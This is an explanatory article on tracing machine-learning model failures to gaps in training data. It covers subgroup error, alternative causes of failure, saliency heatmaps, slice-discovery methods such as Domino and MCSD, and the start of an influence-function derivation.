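# Tracing model failures to gaps in training data

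## How missing training data causes failures

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and it often does badly on kinds of input that were rare in its training data. Developers therefore tend to suspect a gap in the data when a model fails on some kind of input. They can now use several methods to examine the model's internals for evidence of gaps, including ones nobody had suspected. How much these methods can establish depends on what counts as a gap and on what else could cause the same errors.

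Suppose a classifier that sorts pet photographs into cats and dogs is right 95% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time on photos with snow on the ground, which make up 2% of its training data. If snow is equally rare among 10,000 test photos, the classifier makes 500 errors, 60 of them on the 200 snow photos. Raising accuracy on those photos to match the rest (95.5%) would improve overall accuracy by only half a point, so a developer who watches the overall figure could easily miss the problem. As *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) sets out, overall error is in general an average of the subgroups' errors, weighted by each subgroup's share of the population.

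Real models can show a wider gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to tell blond hair from dark. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst of four groups (men and women, blond and dark-haired). The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

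### The basic terms

The training set is the collection of examples from which the model learns, each an input (such as a photo) with a label (such as "cat" or "dog"). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. Classifiers commonly use −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set small. To do this, the training program computes the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

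A neural network computes its answer in layers, and the numbers passed between layers are its activations. An embedding is a list of these numbers that represents one input. Inputs that the network processes similarly have embeddings that are close together.

A subgroup is a set of inputs that share a property, here snow. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, so it depends on how the inputs are divided into subgroups. Suppose the 200 snow photos show 140 dogs and 60 cats, and the classifier gets 130 of the dogs right but only 10 of the cats. Accuracy in snow is still 70%, but accuracy on cats in snow is 17%.

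Scarce training data can cause failures in two ways, and the CelebA experiments show both. When Sagawa and colleagues put a strong penalty on large parameters, the network could no longer fit every training image. Training then minimised the average loss by fitting the other groups better than the worst group, where accuracy was 40.4% even on the training images. With ordinary settings, accuracy on training images was at least 99.9% in every group, but the worst group still scored only 41.1% on new images. This is probably because a handful of examples is compatible with many rules, including memorisation, and more examples would have ruled out some of the bad ones.

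### What makes a small subgroup a gap

A subgroup is underrepresented, or has a data gap, if adding more examples of it to the training set would reduce the model's errors on it. This is a counterfactual definition: it compares the model that exists with one that nobody has trained yet. In symbols, there is a gap in subgroup g if

E(D) − E(D + k) > 0

where E(D) is the average error rate on g of models that a given procedure trains on the dataset D, and D + k is the same dataset with k further examples of g. The average matters because training involves chance. Retraining on an identical dataset can return a different model, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out, and without the average one lucky rerun could pass for a gap.

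The definition still leaves some details open. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that a counterfactual about data must specify the behaviour being measured, the change to the data, and the process that turns the changed data into a new model. For the pet classifier, these might be the error rate on snow photos, the addition of 2,000 correctly labelled snow photos split evenly between cats and dogs, and training from scratch with the old settings. If all 2,000 added photos showed dogs instead, the answer may well reverse.

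A formula from Rolf and colleagues makes it plainer why size alone does not settle the matter. They model a subgroup's error roughly as

a·m^(−p) + b·n^(−q) + c

where m is the number of training examples from the subgroup and n is the number from all subgroups together. The first term shrinks as the subgroup grows, the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and c is a floor that no amount of data removes. Suppose the pet classifier had 2,000 snow photos, and take p to be one half. If 25 of the 30 points of error in snow come from the first term, then quadrupling the snow photos halves that term and the error falls to about 17.5%. If only 2 points come from it, the same 6,000 extra photos bring the error down to about 29%. On the day of the test, the two classifiers look exactly alike.

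A group's percentage of the training set also doesn't show how many examples the group has. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a benchmark dataset of chest X-rays in which the smallest group makes up 2.6% of the training set, or 7,846 images. In a bird photo dataset it lists, the smallest group makes up 1.2%, or 56 images.

Small groups do not reliably fail, either. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images, with an overall accuracy of 87%. Accuracy was 81% on the 711 images of patients with a body mass index above 40, which is consistent with a data gap. But it was 92% on the 908 images that showed a lung lesion, and only 80% on the 5,454 images with fluid in the lungs, about a quarter of the test set.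 Some of this variation reflects how common enlarged hearts are in each group. The network correctly classified 94% of normal hearts but only 47% of enlarged ones, so its accuracy tends to be higher where the condition is rare. Even so, a developer who ranked these groups by size would have picked the wrong ones to worry about. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used intensive-care records and found that raising a subgroup's share or count did not reliably raise its accuracy.

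A gap is easiest to recognise when someone has made it on purpose. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) used an image collection that sorts a hundred kinds of thing into twenty broader classes. In each class, it removed a large fraction of the images of one kind, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". Adding images from a reserve pool raised accuracy on those kinds, as the definition of a gap requires. The paper also studied a classifier of old and young faces, using a dataset in which the link between age and gender had been deliberately strengthened. The hard cases were old women and young men, who were not a rare subgroup, since they made up a third of the dataset.

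### Other causes of the same failure

The face classifier is an example of spurious correlation, in which a feature goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. If most of the snow photos show dogs, the pet classifier may use snow as a sign of "dog" and mislabel the cats in those photos. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built an extreme case in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by putting every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. Their network then sorted pictures of only sky or only bamboo into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy. This kind of failure is hard to separate from a data gap, because adding photos of cats in snow would both weaken the correlation and fill a gap. Adding snow photos with the old mix of cats and dogs might do little.

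Wrong labels are another possible cause. Perhaps the annotators mistook small, snow-covered dogs for cats. More photos labeled by the same annotators would then teach the model the same mistakes. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a medical example in which a language model derives disease labels from radiology reports, and the quality of the labels varies with the language of the report. Wrong labels may matter more than scarce data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed up to all of a disadvantaged group's training examples and found this less harmful than wrong labels combined with features that reveal group membership.

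Some inputs are inherently harder than others. A white cat on snow, for example, has little contrast with its background. In the X-ray study, images that the beam crossed from front to back magnify the outline of the heart. The network did slightly worse on them than on back-to-front images (87% against 89%), although the test set contained more than five times as many front-to-back images. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), differences in the inputs explained more of the gap between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income than for predicting public health coverage.

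In other cases the input lacks the information the model needs. If glare completely hides the animal, adding training photos with the same glare will not help the model identify it. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, may be a medical example. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) cites a hospital study in which the devices missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, and attributes this to readings that are too high on darker skin. A model that receives only the reading cannot correct this error.

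The world may also change between training and use. If owners switch to phones that give snow a blue tint, adding more photos from the old phones will not help much. In the limiting case, a group has no training examples, which is both a gap in the data and a change between training and use. Yang and colleagues treat this case separately from imbalance.

Finally, the fault may lie in the model or its training. Adebayo and colleagues mention a coding error that resets some of the parameters after training. The training method may also work well on average but poorly on a subgroup. Sagawa and colleagues left the CelebA dataset unchanged, minimised the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and kept the strong penalty on large parameters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% to 86.7%, with average accuracy at 93.5%.

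Several of these causes can operate together, and the same pattern of errors can fit many of them. Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, imagine a 95%-accurate classifier much like this one and ask for a test on which the rival explanations predict different results. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) likewise recommends that practitioners investigate the cause before choosing a remedy. Roy and colleagues built an automated diagnostic to tell two causes apart, and it sorted all 144 simulated cases correctly. But when they ran it on the wrong columns of data, it recognised none of 48 cases and gave no warning.

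### Three signals from inside the model

Error counts measure a model's outputs without examining how it produced them. Other methods look inside the model, using input gradients, per-example parameter gradients or activations. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that explanations based on input features, training data and internal components share much of their mathematics, though they are used to answer different questions.

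An input gradient measures how much the model's output changes when each pixel of a photo changes slightly and the parameters stay fixed. A picture of these values is one kind of saliency map, or heatmap. High values on the snowy ground instead of the animal would suggest that the pet classifier relies on the snow. The calculation doesn't use the training set, so two training sets that produced the same parameters would give the same map, even if one had twenty snow photos and the other had twenty thousand.

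A per-example parameter gradient does bring in the training set. It measures how the loss on one example responds to each parameter, and so gives the direction in which that example would push the model. Write q for a snow cat that the classifier gets wrong, z for a training photo and η for a small step size. One training step on z changes the loss on q by approximately

−η · (gradient for q) · (gradient for z)

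where the last product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With just two parameters, let the gradient for q be (2, −1). A training photo with gradient (1, −1) gives a product of 3, so a step on it lowers the loss on the snow cat. One with gradient (−2, 0.5) gives −4.5, and a step on it raises the loss. Scores of this kind can rank every photo in the training set, but a missing photo has no gradient until somebody obtains it. They also concern one small step, whereas the definition of a gap concerns a whole new round of training.

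Activations show which inputs the network represents similarly. If the 60 failing snow photos have embeddings that lie close together, the errors probably share a property. If few training photos also lie nearby, a gap in the training data becomes a more plausible cause, but so does a new camera. Closeness doesn't reflect labels, as the analysis by Li and colleagues shows, so training on two neighbouring photos may push the model in opposite directions. The network's own embeddings can also mislead because a network that has memorised the few images of older women in its training data may represent them quite differently from new images of older women. For that reason, Jain and colleagues took their embeddings from a separate, general-purpose model.

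### Where, why and what to change

"The classifier fails in snow because it had too few snow photos" combines claims that need different evidence. The first claim, that it fails in snow, is about where the errors occur, and a developer can check it by counting errors on labelled photos. This check needs enough photos, because an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way with 200 photos and about twenty points with 20.

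Saying which data caused the failure is a separate claim about the training set. The cause may be missing data, as with the beavers, or particular examples that are present. According to *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024), a small number of training examples often accounts for a disproportionate share of a model's errors on the group where it performs worst.

The claim about repair, that a given change would reduce the errors, does not follow from either of the other two. D3M removes harmful training examples and adds none. On one version of CelebA, it improved on the common practice of cutting groups to equal size, while discarding 2.4 times fewer images. Sagawa and colleagues improved their CelebA networks without changing the data. A repair can therefore work without reversing the cause of the failure, and a developer who correctly identifies the cause may find that the missing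 photos can't be collected. To test a proposed repair directly, a developer has to make the change, retrain the model (more than once if results vary a lot by chance), and count the errors on snow photos that were not in the training data.

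## Finding gaps from patterns among errors

A developer can count errors on snow photos only if somebody has marked which photos show snow, and usually nobody has. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some classifiers that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays have learned to look for chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. These classifiers often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, an error that could be fatal. Hospital data may not record which X-rays show drains, so developers can't just sort the errors by whether a drain is present.

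A doctor who saw the missed X-rays side by side might notice that none of them shows a drain, and would know that a drain is a treatment, not a sign of disease. The pixels and labels don't contain that knowledge. This is the best reason to show people what a model's errors have in common. Heatmaps mark the parts of each input that most affected the model's output. Slice discovery finds groups of inputs on which the model often fails.

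### How heatmaps work

The simplest heatmap comes straight from the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A neural network is not linear, but for small changes to a particular photo I₀ its score S for a class behaves almost as if it were:

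S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each pixel of a colour photo has three values and so three entries in w, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The maps contain information about where the object is, even though the network learned only from image labels. In a competition to locate objects in photos, boxes drawn from these maps were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had learned from marked locations.

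A gradient can also be zero for the very feature that decided the outcome. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a tiny network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a lot of snow in a photo might raise the pet classifier's "dog" score so high that small changes to the snow no longer affect the score.

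Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of pixel i is

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photo. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is one half, and the score is (2 − 0) · ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds in general: the scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Suppose the pet classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photo of a cat in snow and 0.1 for a black image. The pixels then share out 0.8 between them, and a developer can add up how much of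 it falls on the snow.

The choice of baseline affects the scores. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for a black pixel, so the fur of a black cat can get no score even if the classifier depends on it, while white snow has the largest possible difference. The path also affects the scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients credits the entire change to x₁, while an older method from economics, which averages over many paths, credits half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such results fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

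Grad-CAM gives up fine detail for a map that is specific to one class. It works on a late convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the photo the network has detected a certain pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute a weight for each feature map A_k by averaging the gradient of the class score y over all grid positions:

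w_k = average over (i, j) of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

They then combine the maps and keep only positive values:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j))

Suppose one feature map responds to snow and has a weight of 2 for "dog", and another responds to pointed ears and has a weight of −0.5. At a spot on the ground where the snow map is 3 and the ear map is 0, L is 6. At a spot on the cat's head where the maps are 0 and 4, the sum is −2, so L is 0. The heatmap, typically a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the photo, would highlight the ground.

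To check that such maps reflect what the network uses, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photos and measured how much the score changed. Grad-CAM's ranking of the patches agreed with this test better than rival methods' rankings did, but the agreement was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.25 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

### Finding a misleading feature

The same researchers used Grad-CAM to trace a failure to the training data. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on held-out images from the search engine but reached only 82% at test time, and the heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had seen about 55 female doctors and 17 male nurses. The researchers added more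 of both while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

This is close to the ideal use of a heatmap. The map suggested a cause that overall accuracy had hidden, this led to a specific change in the data, and retraining gave a better model. Scarcity is less clearly the cause, because the new images both enlarged two small groups and broke the link between gender and job.

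A more famous case shows how a heatmap can expose a problem that no test score reveals. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. To explain individual decisions, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the model. Each unit j divides its share R_j among the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

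R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j

The scores that reach the pixels add up to the original output. The neural network's scores were concentrated on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were concentrated on a small line of text in the lower left corner that named the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse photos had this text, and it was distinctive of horse photos.

The researchers then tested the suspicion directly. Cutting the tag out of horse photos greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari switched the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". A heatmap alone could mislead, but the paste test doesn't depend on any heatmap formula. The paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

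Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the paper also introduces Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters them. The method computes a heatmap for every photo of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups similar maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. A large jump between successive eigenvalues indicates that the groups are well separated. A person then looks at a few groups instead of hundreds of maps. For the horse photos, the analysis returned four groups. The maps in one group centred on the horse and rider, and those in another centred on hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two groups centred on the tag, one for upright photos and one for wide ones.

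The clustering also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. For photos of aeroplanes, the network relied partly on the padding added to make each photo square, which usually continued a plain blue sky. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the output. Test accuracy did not reveal either fault because the test photos shared the quirks of the training photos.

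In the horse case, the implied remedy is to remove the tags or to add them to photos of other things too. Adding more horse photos probably wouldn't have fixed the problem, because four fifths of the existing ones already had no tag.

A heatmap can reveal a misleading feature because the feature is in the photo, but it can't directly show that a group is missing from the training set. If the pet classifier had never seen a hairless cat and labeled one "dog", the heatmap would divide the "dog" score among the skin, the ears and the background of that one photo. In the hospital example, the maps only marked faces and hair, and someone had to count the male nurses to find out how few there were. Heatmaps explain one input at a time, so, as Jain and colleagues point out, learning about a whole dataset from them means examining many by hand. User studies can test whether people then draw the right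 conclusions.

### Searching for groups of errors

Slice discovery looks for failing groups directly. It needs a trained classifier and labelled examples that were not in the training data, because large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to group. For the pet classifier, a developer would embed 10,000 held-out photos and cluster them so that the photos in a cluster have similar embeddings and similar outcomes. The developer would then rank the clusters by how badly the classifier does on them and find words to describe the worst. If the method works, one of these descriptions will be "cats in snow".

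The clustering has to use both embeddings and errors. With embeddings alone, it might return snow photos, night photos and kittens, whether or not the classifier fails on them. It would group unrelated images if it used only errors. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a random sample of misclassified images has a very high error rate but may fit no single description.

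Domino is a well-documented method of this kind. It takes its embeddings of ordinary photos from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text so that a picture and a matching phrase receive similar embeddings. It compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers and then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if a simple random process had produced them. The process first assigns each photo to one of 25 slices, where slice j has probability p_j. It then makes three independent draws from distributions that belong to that slice:

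- the embedding z, from a normal distribution with mean μ_j and variances V_j;
- the true label y, from the slice's proportions of cats and dogs, P_j;
- the classifier's prediction ŷ, from a second set of proportions, Q_j.

Fitting the model means finding the values that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_j p_j · N(z_i; μ_j, V_j) · P_j(y_i)^γ · Q_j(ŷ_i)^γ

where i runs over photos and N is the normal density. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely each photo is to belong to each slice, and then updates every slice's parameters to suit its likely members.

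The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose the classifier predicts "dog" for 90% of slice A and 10% of slice B. With γ = 1, a "dog" prediction multiplies the odds that a photo belongs to A rather than B by nine, and a modest difference in a few of the 128 embedding values could cancel that out. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which raises the factor to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. They had found that appending each photo's loss to its embedding often failed, probably because the other values outweighed it. They advise users to lower γ if the slices look incoherent and to raise it if the classifier does not do badly on them, so this step also depends on a person's judgement.

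Most of the 25 slices will contain few errors, so Domino ranks them by the total difference across classes between true labels and predictions, Σ|Q_j − P_j|. If a slice is 90% cats but the classifier calls 70% of it "dog", the difference is 0.6 for each class and the slice scores 1.2. If labels and predictions occur in the same proportions, the slice scores 0. A slice with equal numbers of cats and dogs would therefore score 0 even if the classifier got every one wrong. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting each slice from a single kind of outcome, such as cats that the classifier called dogs.

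Domino's last step is to describe the slice. It averages the embeddings of the slice's photos and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, which leaves what distinguishes these cats from cats in general. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest. For one collection of photos, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

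### How well Domino recovers planted slices

Such a method is hard to test on a real model because nobody has a full list of the groups on which the model fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built datasets with a known problem, trained a model on each, and kept those in which accuracy on the affected group was at least ten points lower than elsewhere. This gave 1,235 test cases from photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had one of three problems: a group was rare, making up 1% to 10% of its class; the label was correlated with an unrelated attribute; or some of one group's labels were wrong.

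Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For about 35% of the rare groups in photos, the first phrase it returned was the group's name or a synonym, and for 57% the name was among the first ten phrases. This would help a developer who had no idea where to look, but Domino missed nearly two thirds of the planted slices, so it can't show that a model has no problems.

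The 36% is also less informative about data gaps than it might seem, because only 202 of the test cases involved a rare group, while 706 involved a correlation and 327 involved wrong labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that rare groups were generally harder to recover than the others, and suggest that this is because they are so infrequent. A group that is scarce in the training set is usually scarce in the held-out set too, so there may be few errors for the algorithm to cluster. However, some apparent misses may be successes, since a trained model can fail on groups that nobody planted.

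In tests on trained photo models, Domino did worse when it used the failing classifier's own activations instead of CLIP's embeddings. Of the ten images it ranked highest in a slice, the share that belonged to the planted slice fell by nearly 15 percentage points on average. The drop was much smaller for correlation slices, possibly because a network that relies on chest drains has to represent them somewhere in its activations. A network that has hardly seen any beavers may never have learned what sets them apart, in which case its activations would be a poor place to look for the gap.

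Finding correlation slices may not require such elaborate methods. A simple baseline that groups photos by true label and prediction (for example, cats called dogs) recovered these slices better than Domino's mixture model did.

### Other ways to find the groups

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020, is a predecessor of Domino. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it as compressing each class's embeddings separately to very few dimensions, then clustering the result. When they gave GEORGE the same embeddings as Domino, it came second at finding rare groups and wrong labels in photos, with about half the precision of Domino's mixture model.

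PlaneSpot compresses further, reducing the classifier's activations for each photo of one class to two numbers, so that the photos become points on a plane. It adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, then clusters the photos by fitting a mixture of normal distributions, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. It ranks each cluster by its error rate times its number of errors. A cluster of 200 photos with 60 errors scores 0.3 × 60 = 18, while a cluster of 10 photos with 8 errors scores 6.4. But a cluster of 9,800 photos with 440 errors would score 19.8 and rank above both, although the classifier gets over 95% of it right. The ranking therefore depends on how finely the algorithm divides the easy photos.

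Plumb and colleagues tested PlaneSpot on artificial images of coloured shapes, where they could be sure that a model failed only on the groups they had planted. In 100 such tests, PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted groups on average, and Domino found 64%. A group counted as found if at least 80% of its images fell in clusters where at least 80% of the images belonged to that group. On real photos, with both thresholds relaxed to 50%, PlaneSpot found 48% and Domino 38%. All the methods tested did worse when a model had several failing groups, partly because they tended to merge two groups into one.

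Jain and colleagues look for a direction in embedding space rather than for clusters. For each class, they train a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on CLIP embeddings to separate the photos the original model got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the boundary runs from easy photos to hard ones, and each photo's score is its position along that direction. The method also tests whether the errors have a pattern. If the linear classifier can predict errors on photos it hasn't seen, the errors have something in common; otherwise, they may be scattered.

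On the face dataset with the strengthened link between age and gender, 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors showed old women or young men. On the collection with beavers and other kinds of thing removed, the caption for the removed kind ranked first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%. These results are impressive, though the candidate captions covered only the kinds of thing in each class. When the researchers trained a fairly weak classifier on ten kinds of object without planting a flaw, the hard images included white cats on grass and black dogs. The method finds only one direction per class, so it may confusingly blend two unrelated problems in the same class.

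### Manifold compactness and language-model prompts

More recent work has tried to define what makes a slice coherent. Earlier methods encouraged coherence indirectly, through clustering, and researchers measured it by comparing slices with groups that somebody had already labelled. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure that needs no such labels. It links each held-out example to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Write q_ij = 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 if not. The manifold compactness of a slice S is

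MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ q_ij

with the sum over all pairs in the slice. If each photo in a slice has, on average, seven of its ten nearest neighbours in the slice, the compactness is 7. In a collection of faces, compactness always rose when the researchers went from a broad group, such as men, to a narrower one, such as blond men. Variance, a more familiar measure of spread, did not always fall as it should have.

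Their algorithm, MCSD, searches for a slice that has both high loss and high compactness. It gives each example a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ_i w_i·l_i + λ · Σ_i Σ_j w_i·w_j·q_ij

where l_i is the model's loss on example i and λ sets the importance of coherence. The weights may add up to at most a fixed share of the dataset, and the examples with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the user removes the first and runs the algorithm again. Because it uses only the loss, MCSD also works for tasks other than classification, such as locating cars and pedestrians in a street scene.

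Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with three earlier methods on planted slices from the benchmark that accompanied Domino. One of them, Spotlight, searches the embedding space for a region of high loss. For each kind of problem, the table gives the percentage of the ten highest-ranked examples that belonged to the planted slice.

| Method | Correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
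| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

MCSD performs best throughout, and its result for rare groups is encouraging for anyone who wants to find data gaps. But the results don't match the earlier papers well. PlaneSpot comes last here, after coming first in its own paper. Domino does better on rare groups than on correlations, the reverse of the result in its own paper. All three papers that introduced a new method ranked it first. The results seem to depend heavily on the test data and settings, so a developer can't use a benchmark to predict how often a method will succeed on a new model. MCSD's design also makes very small groups harder to find. If only five held-out photos show hairless cats, each has at most four others as neighbours, which limits how compact the group can be. And since the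 user fixes the slice's size in advance, the algorithm may fill it with other photos.

Large language models have made a different approach practical, in which a person describes a group in words and a language model picks out the examples that belong to it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this called SemSlicer. Its running example is a classifier of toxic comments that has wrongly flagged a few harmless comments about Muslims. To find out if this is a general problem, a developer needs all the comments related to Muslims, but a search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. With SemSlicer, the developer enters the word "Muslim", and the tool writes a yes-or-no question, adds some worked examples, and has a language model answer the question for every comment. The paper also reports that in 20 popular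 projects on a platform for evaluating models, developers almost always defined groups by existing annotations or by properties that a short program can compute, such as text length.

SemSlicer requires somebody to suspect a group first. It then selects examples by meaning, whether or not the model got them right. Slice discovery algorithms favour errors, which can give a false impression of the group. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. An algorithm that returns only the other 10% would suggest that the model always fails on such photos. The two approaches can be combined by having an algorithm suggest a group and a language model collect a fair sample of it.

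### From a slice to a request for data

Suppose an algorithm returns 60 held-out photos and the developer sees that most show cats in snow. Before asking for more such photos, the developer has to test the classifier on a fresh sample of cats in snow, count how many such photos are in the training set, and find out whether having too few of them is one reason for the errors.

Slice discovery algorithms can help describe what a model's errors have in common and sometimes help choose new photos. They don't establish that the model needs more examples with the shared property. Domino, PlaneSpot, MCSD and the method of failure directions all use a trained model and held-out examples, without examining the training set. A developer could run a tool like SemSlicer on the training data to count the examples with that property, but the count wouldn't establish what caused the errors either.

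Domino returns the same kind of result, a set of photos with a phrase, whether a planted slice reflects a rare group, a correlation or wrong labels. For the pet classifier, the remedies would be, respectively, to collect more photos of cats in snow, remove some of the photos of dogs in snow, or relabel existing photos. Similarly, the method of failure directions found both the removed beavers, which were scarce, and the old women, whose errors came from a correlation.

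Jain and colleagues came closest to completing the chain. They added the images from the reserve pool that the failure direction marked as hardest. This raised accuracy on the removed kinds more than adding the same number of random images, or the images the model was least confident about, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The comparison with random images shows that the direction helped choose useful data, beyond the benefit of having more. For cases without a reserve pool, they propose feeding the captions to an image generator and training on the pictures it produces. But scarcity was the right diagnosis in the beaver experiment because the researchers had created the shortage themselves.

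To test PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues created every failing group by mislabeling its training images, since this was the most reliable way to make a model fail. PlaneSpot found many of these groups, but adding more images with labels from the same source would have reinforced the errors.

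## Finding gaps by computing the influence of training examples

Unlike slice discovery, data attribution examines the training set. It scores every training example by its effect on a chosen output, such as the loss on one misclassified photo. It is well suited to finding data gaps because these scores estimate, without retraining, how the model would differ if it had been trained on other data.

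The direct way to measure a training photo's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Doing this for each of 10,000 photos takes 10,000 retrainings, or more if results vary by chance. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, replace the retraining with a formula. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute them for neural networks.

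### Deriving the influence function

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ_i L(z_i, θ)

Removing an example is an abrupt change, so the derivation starts by giving one training photo z a small extra weight ε instead. Training then minimises R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ). Each photo already has a weight of 1/n, so setting ε to −1/n removes z, and setting it to 1/n counts z twice.

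At a minimum the gradient is zero. If the extra weight moves the parameters from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, then

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε·∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

When Δ is small, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Since θ̂ was a minimum, ∇R(θ̂) is zero and only HΔ remains. In the second term ε is already small, so the gradient at θ̂ will do. Write g_z for this gradient. The equation becomes HΔ + ε·g_z ≈ 0, which gives

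Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ g_z

The loss on a failing photo q changes by about g_q · Δ, where g_q is the gradient for q. With ε = −1/n, the result is

change in loss on q from removing z ≈ (1/n) · g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

A positive score means that z helps the model with q, and a negative score means that it does harm.

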